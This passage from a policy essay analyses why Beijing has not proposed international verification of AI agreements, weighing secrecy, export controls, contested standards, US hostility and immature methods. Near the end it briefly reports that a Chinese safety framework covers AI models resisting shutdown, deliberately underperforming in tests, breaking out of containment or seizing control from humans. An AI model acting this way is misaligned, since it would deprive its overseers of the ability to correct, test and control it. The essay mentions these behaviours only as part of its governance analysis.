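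The secrecy explanation also predicts that officials will be readier to discuss checks that reveal little. The 2025 Action Plan partly bears this out, since it encourages countries to recognise one another's safety tests, which a laboratory can run without seeing a model's weights. But officials have not taken up the less revealing ways of checking whether a state keeps its promises. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification*, much as Dong Ting does, that new tools could allow checks without exposing the secrets of states or firms. Beijing could call for joint research on such tools without letting anyone into a data centre. Its silence about them is evidence against the idea that secrecy is the only reason verification is missing from its proposals.

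### The fear of freezing the gap

A country that is behind has reason to dislike rules that hold everyone where they are. Chinese officials already make this argument about nuclear weapons. In the white paper, they ask the states with the largest arsenals to make verifiable, legally binding cuts first, while the other nuclear powers join the talks "when conditions are ripe". If Beijing applied the same reasoning to AI, it would expect the United States, which has by far the most computing power, to accept limits and inspectors first.

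Chinese experts say they suspect the motives behind safety proposals. AI Safety in China reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University objects to frameworks that Washington writes alone. Cai also warned against making AI security "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. At the 2026 conference in Shanghai, Graylin and colleagues heard more complaints about export controls and blacklists than about tariffs, and the most common request was for Washington to take Chinese firms off its lists. Several people also told them that if Americans really cared about safety, they would let Chinese laboratories have more chips, because a laboratory short of computing power cuts corners on testing.

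The last argument is partly self-serving. A laboratory with more chips might not use them for safety tests, and the same visitors found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of obeying the rules. But the wider suspicion has some basis. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of AI, a founding member of CnAISDA, on its Entity List, which restricts trade with named organisations. AI Frontiers expected the listing to discourage even the exchanges that it does not forbid. Officials in Beijing could reasonably conclude that a reputation for safety work does not protect a Chinese institution.

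A duty to declare large training runs would not freeze the gap between the United States and China, because a developer could declare a bigger run each year. A cap on computing power could even help the country that is behind. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, and they estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times that many. They concede that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Some Americans oppose any such agreement, including Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. So some people in each country expect an agreement to benefit the other.

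The risk that inspectors' findings would be used for export controls is more serious for Beijing than the freeze, because inspectors would learn about chips whatever the agreement covered. Negotiators could promise not to use the findings for trade enforcement, but Chinese firms could not check whether that promise was kept.

Chinese models have come much closer to the American frontier in 2026, but Beijing has not started to talk about verification. That is only weak evidence against this explanation, because the chip shortage and the export controls remain. An easing of the controls would be a better test.

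### Whose safety standards?

Some Chinese scholars object to the standards that inspectors would apply. Dong argues that, from Beijing's perspective, an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models is inseparable from those companies' interests. She cites Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company at first gave only to selected institutions. She thinks access to such models depends more on geopolitical camp than on safety record.

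Standards can protect the firms that help write them. A test that requires expensive documentation favours a company with a large compliance department, and a threshold set just above one firm's current model will burden its next competitor. But Dong's example concerns who could use a model, and a rule could restrict access unfairly even if the underlying test, for cyberattack skills for example, was sound. Anthropic also restricted its own product, at some cost in sales.

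Chinese researchers sometimes use Western methods. When the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for frontier risks in 2025, it used Inspect, evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute, AI Frontiers reports. If the objection is to American control of the tests, Beijing could propose tests that both sides write and either side can repeat, as Dong herself recommends. The objection explains why Chinese officials would reject an American verification scheme, but not why they have never offered one of their own.

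### Washington's rejection of global AI governance

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. That September Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* notes that the US AI Safety Institute had dropped "safety" from its name by June 2025, and that the international network of such institutes had done the same by December.

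A government that takes this view is very unlikely to admit international inspectors, so a Chinese verification plan would have found no partner in Washington. Chinese experts also doubt that an agreement would last. People whom Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai were willing to cooperate but did not trust the United States to honour what it signed. In the white paper, officials recall that "a certain country" left two missile treaties with Moscow. One was the 1987 treaty that introduced missile-site inspections. The United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

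American hostility may have prolonged Beijing's silence on verification, but the silence began earlier. When Beijing issued its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the Biden administration was preparing to attend the Bletchley summit, and it raised extreme risks at the Geneva talks the following May. Chinese officials did not mention verification then either.

American opposition should have made it less risky for Beijing to propose inspections. Beijing has called for a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention for years, despite American opposition, and has lost nothing by doing so. If it had called for AI inspections in 2025, the United States would have refused those too, and developing countries would have seen which government was blocking safety. Beijing passed up this easy diplomatic victory, which suggests that officials either did not think of proposing inspections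 or did not want to be held to the idea later.

In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2025, Donald Trump promised an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He meant using AI to check for biological weapons, not checking AI. The American and Chinese governments now both say they want verification for biology, the field that worries many AI safety researchers most, but neither has extended the idea to AI models.

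American companies have since gone further than their government. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major developers asked Washington on 28 July 2026 to support tools that would help humanity set the pace of automated AI development. The two governments' talks in 2026 have produced a channel for incidents but no limit that either side could verify. If Washington offers such a limit, Beijing's response will be much more informative than its past silence.

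### Are the methods too immature?

Chinese experts know that nobody can yet verify a large AI agreement. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University lists verification problems and a lack of strategic trust among the obstacles to deeper cooperation on AI and nuclear weapons. He writes that such capabilities are so sensitive that mutual transparency will be hard to achieve in the near term, and he recommends starting with less sensitive subjects.

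But Beijing asks for verification of biological weapons, where the methods are also poor. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous agent with ordinary equipment and destroy the evidence within hours, and many governments used this as an argument against the proposed verification protocol. If Chinese officials thought immature methods were a reason not to ask for verification, they would not have asked for it for biological weapons.

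Governments have also paid to improve verification methods before agreeing on a treaty. In 1958, five years before the partial test ban, scientists from the Soviet bloc and the West met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. The Venice signatories wanted funds for similar research on AI. The 2025 Action Plan includes a call for research on interpretability, but not on how states could check whether others keep their promises.

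Writing about misuse by terrorists and criminals, Xiao Qian, who has taken part in many unofficial talks, calls the principal obstacles "less technical than political", since experts are already discussing many of the technical questions. This is the easiest subject, because both governments have the same enemies. Checking each other's laboratories would be harder both technically and politically. Even so, immature verification methods explain why Beijing has no detailed plan much better than they explain why it has not raised the subject.

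### Leaving it to the scholars

Chinese scholars do discuss verification. On 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors. The paper draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could and could not verify. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, one of the Chinese co-authors, also wrote a chapter of the Tsinghua report that contains Sun's remarks.

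Verification also comes up in publications closer to the state. Li Yan, who directs a technology institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a government-linked think tank, wrote the opening article of a new journal from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan. Li proposes red lines for risks such as mass casualties or the paralysis of critical infrastructure. If a model crossed one, its developer would have to stop research and deployment at once, and "third-party verification" would begin. Li does not say whether the third party could be foreign. Li also advises countries to tackle easy issues before difficult ones and technology before rules, and lists shared warnings and safety assessment among the early priorities, but not inspections.

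AI Frontiers reports that CnAISDA's panels at the 2025 Shanghai conference also touched on technical verification, probably a new idea for many in the audience. Andrew Yao was milder at a closed-door evening a year later. According to Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), he said that trust would come from open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can reproduce. Xue Lan and others spoke about capability assessment, benchmarks and standards. The published account does not mention inspection, although Yao and Xue both signed the Venice statement, which includes audits and expresses hope for checks between states.

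This arrangement lets officials find out what foreigners would accept without committing themselves. It has worked before in nuclear arms control. Chinese weapons scientists began meeting a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences in the late 1980s, several years before China joined the test-ban negotiations. In the mid-1990s, American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together on techniques for monitoring nuclear material. That programme collapsed at the end of the decade, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Scientists who want to develop AI verification together would face the same danger, and Xiao already asks for venues where researchers can meet without fear of visa problems or trouble for their employers.

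Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019 and have published three reports on terminology. Sun suggests that experts could use such talks to work out which strategic weapons systems, besides nuclear ones, should stay under human control.

Xiao is less comfortable with how little officials say. She notes that Beijing has not publicly set out an agenda for the new dialogue, so the United States has shaped much of what people expect from it. She also describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities understand the risks while governments have the power to act. An official who wanted to propose inspections would need engineers to explain what inspectors should look at, and few foreign ministries employ them.

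This explanation fits the most facts, but partly because it is hard to refute. From outside, an official who is waiting for the right moment looks the same as one who will never agree. Observers could tell them apart if the two governments began to negotiate a specific limit. China's record offers a guide, since its officials talk about verification mainly where a treaty exists or where they want one, and even then they do not always include it. The draft treaty against weapons in outer space that China and Russia proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014 left verification to a possible later protocol, and American diplomats criticised it for that.

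### Is Chinese multilateralism only positioning?

Many Western critics give a simpler explanation, that Beijing supports international bodies to gain influence and has no intention of being bound by them. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports the view that China will use talks as "a performative cover" for complaints about export controls, as critics say it has used earlier arms control and military talks. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, sees WAICO as a bid to compete with Washington and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* finds a similar ambition in the white paper, which has a full chapter on leading security governance in space, cyberspace and AI.

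Chinese officials hardly hide their ambition, but ambition alone does not explain the missing verification. A government that cared only about its image would call for strict inspections, knowing that Washington would refuse, as Beijing can safely do for biological weapons. Chinese officials have been more cautious about AI, possibly because an American president might accept inspections. Many American experts and some companies want verification, and a Chinese proposal would strengthen their case in Washington. If Washington accepted, Beijing would have to open its own laboratories or publicly withdraw its offer.

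Graylin, who attended the 2026 conference, accepts much of the critics' account of Chinese motives but not their conclusion. He argues that WAICO's critics are right about its intent, but that its defenders are right about what it does, which is mostly capacity building. He judges the wider openings that Chinese contacts offered by whether an arrangement would improve on the present situation and create a new "verification surface", meaning something outsiders can check. He gives less weight to whether Beijing would gain prestige from it.

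Several people in Shanghai told him, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for evaluating safety on the model of the IAEA, perhaps linked to the UN. He called this the most concrete multilateral opening he had found. The opening is to shared evaluation, however. The IAEA writes safety standards that states may adopt, and separately sends inspectors whom states with safeguards agreements must admit. The people he met seem to have had something like the standards in mind.

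### How "loss of control" reached the leaders

The strongest reason to expect more from Beijing is that its language has already changed. In July 2023 Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and at the same meeting Zhang Jun, China's ambassador, warned about runaway AI. IDAIS published its first statement three months later. The first version of TC260's safety framework, in September 2024, included the possibility of AI trying to seize control from humans. Xi Jinping used the phrase "loss of control" about AI in July 2026. MIRI notes that version 3.0 of the framework, two months later, covers reports of models that resist shutdown, deliberately underperform in tests or break out of containment.

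Scientists probably contributed to this change, since they advise the state and sit on its committees, but they were not its only cause. Zhang's warning came before the first IDAIS statement. In the DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu links the change to the progress of Chinese models and leaves open whether it is strategic or opportunistic.

Chinese leaders have adopted the phrase "loss of control" but have not taken up verification, which is harder for them to accept. The party has always wanted technology under control, so the phrase was easy to adopt. It supports what regulators already do, such as testing products and monitoring companies, and does not oblige Beijing to do anything for a foreign government. Endorsing verification between states would give other countries a claim on China, and Chinese companies, the security services and the military would all have grounds to object. No Chinese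 ministry has an obvious interest in arguing for verification.

Officials already want independent checks at home, but regulators cannot decide alone to extend them abroad. The foreign ministry has long experience of inspections through the OPCW and the IAEA, but the internet regulator and the technical committees do most of the work on AI safety. Graylin and colleagues found a similar weakness in Washington, which lacks both an office able to carry out a technical arrangement and a political coalition to sustain one.

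It may also be too soon to judge. Thirty-three months passed between the first IDAIS statement and Xi's speech. The Venice signatories raised checks between states in September 2024, and thirty-three months from then is June 2027. If officials have simply not caught up with the scientists, they would probably start mentioning verification at about that time, perhaps first as a subject for joint research. But one example is a very poor basis for a forecast, particularly since checks between states would require much greater concessions from Beijing.
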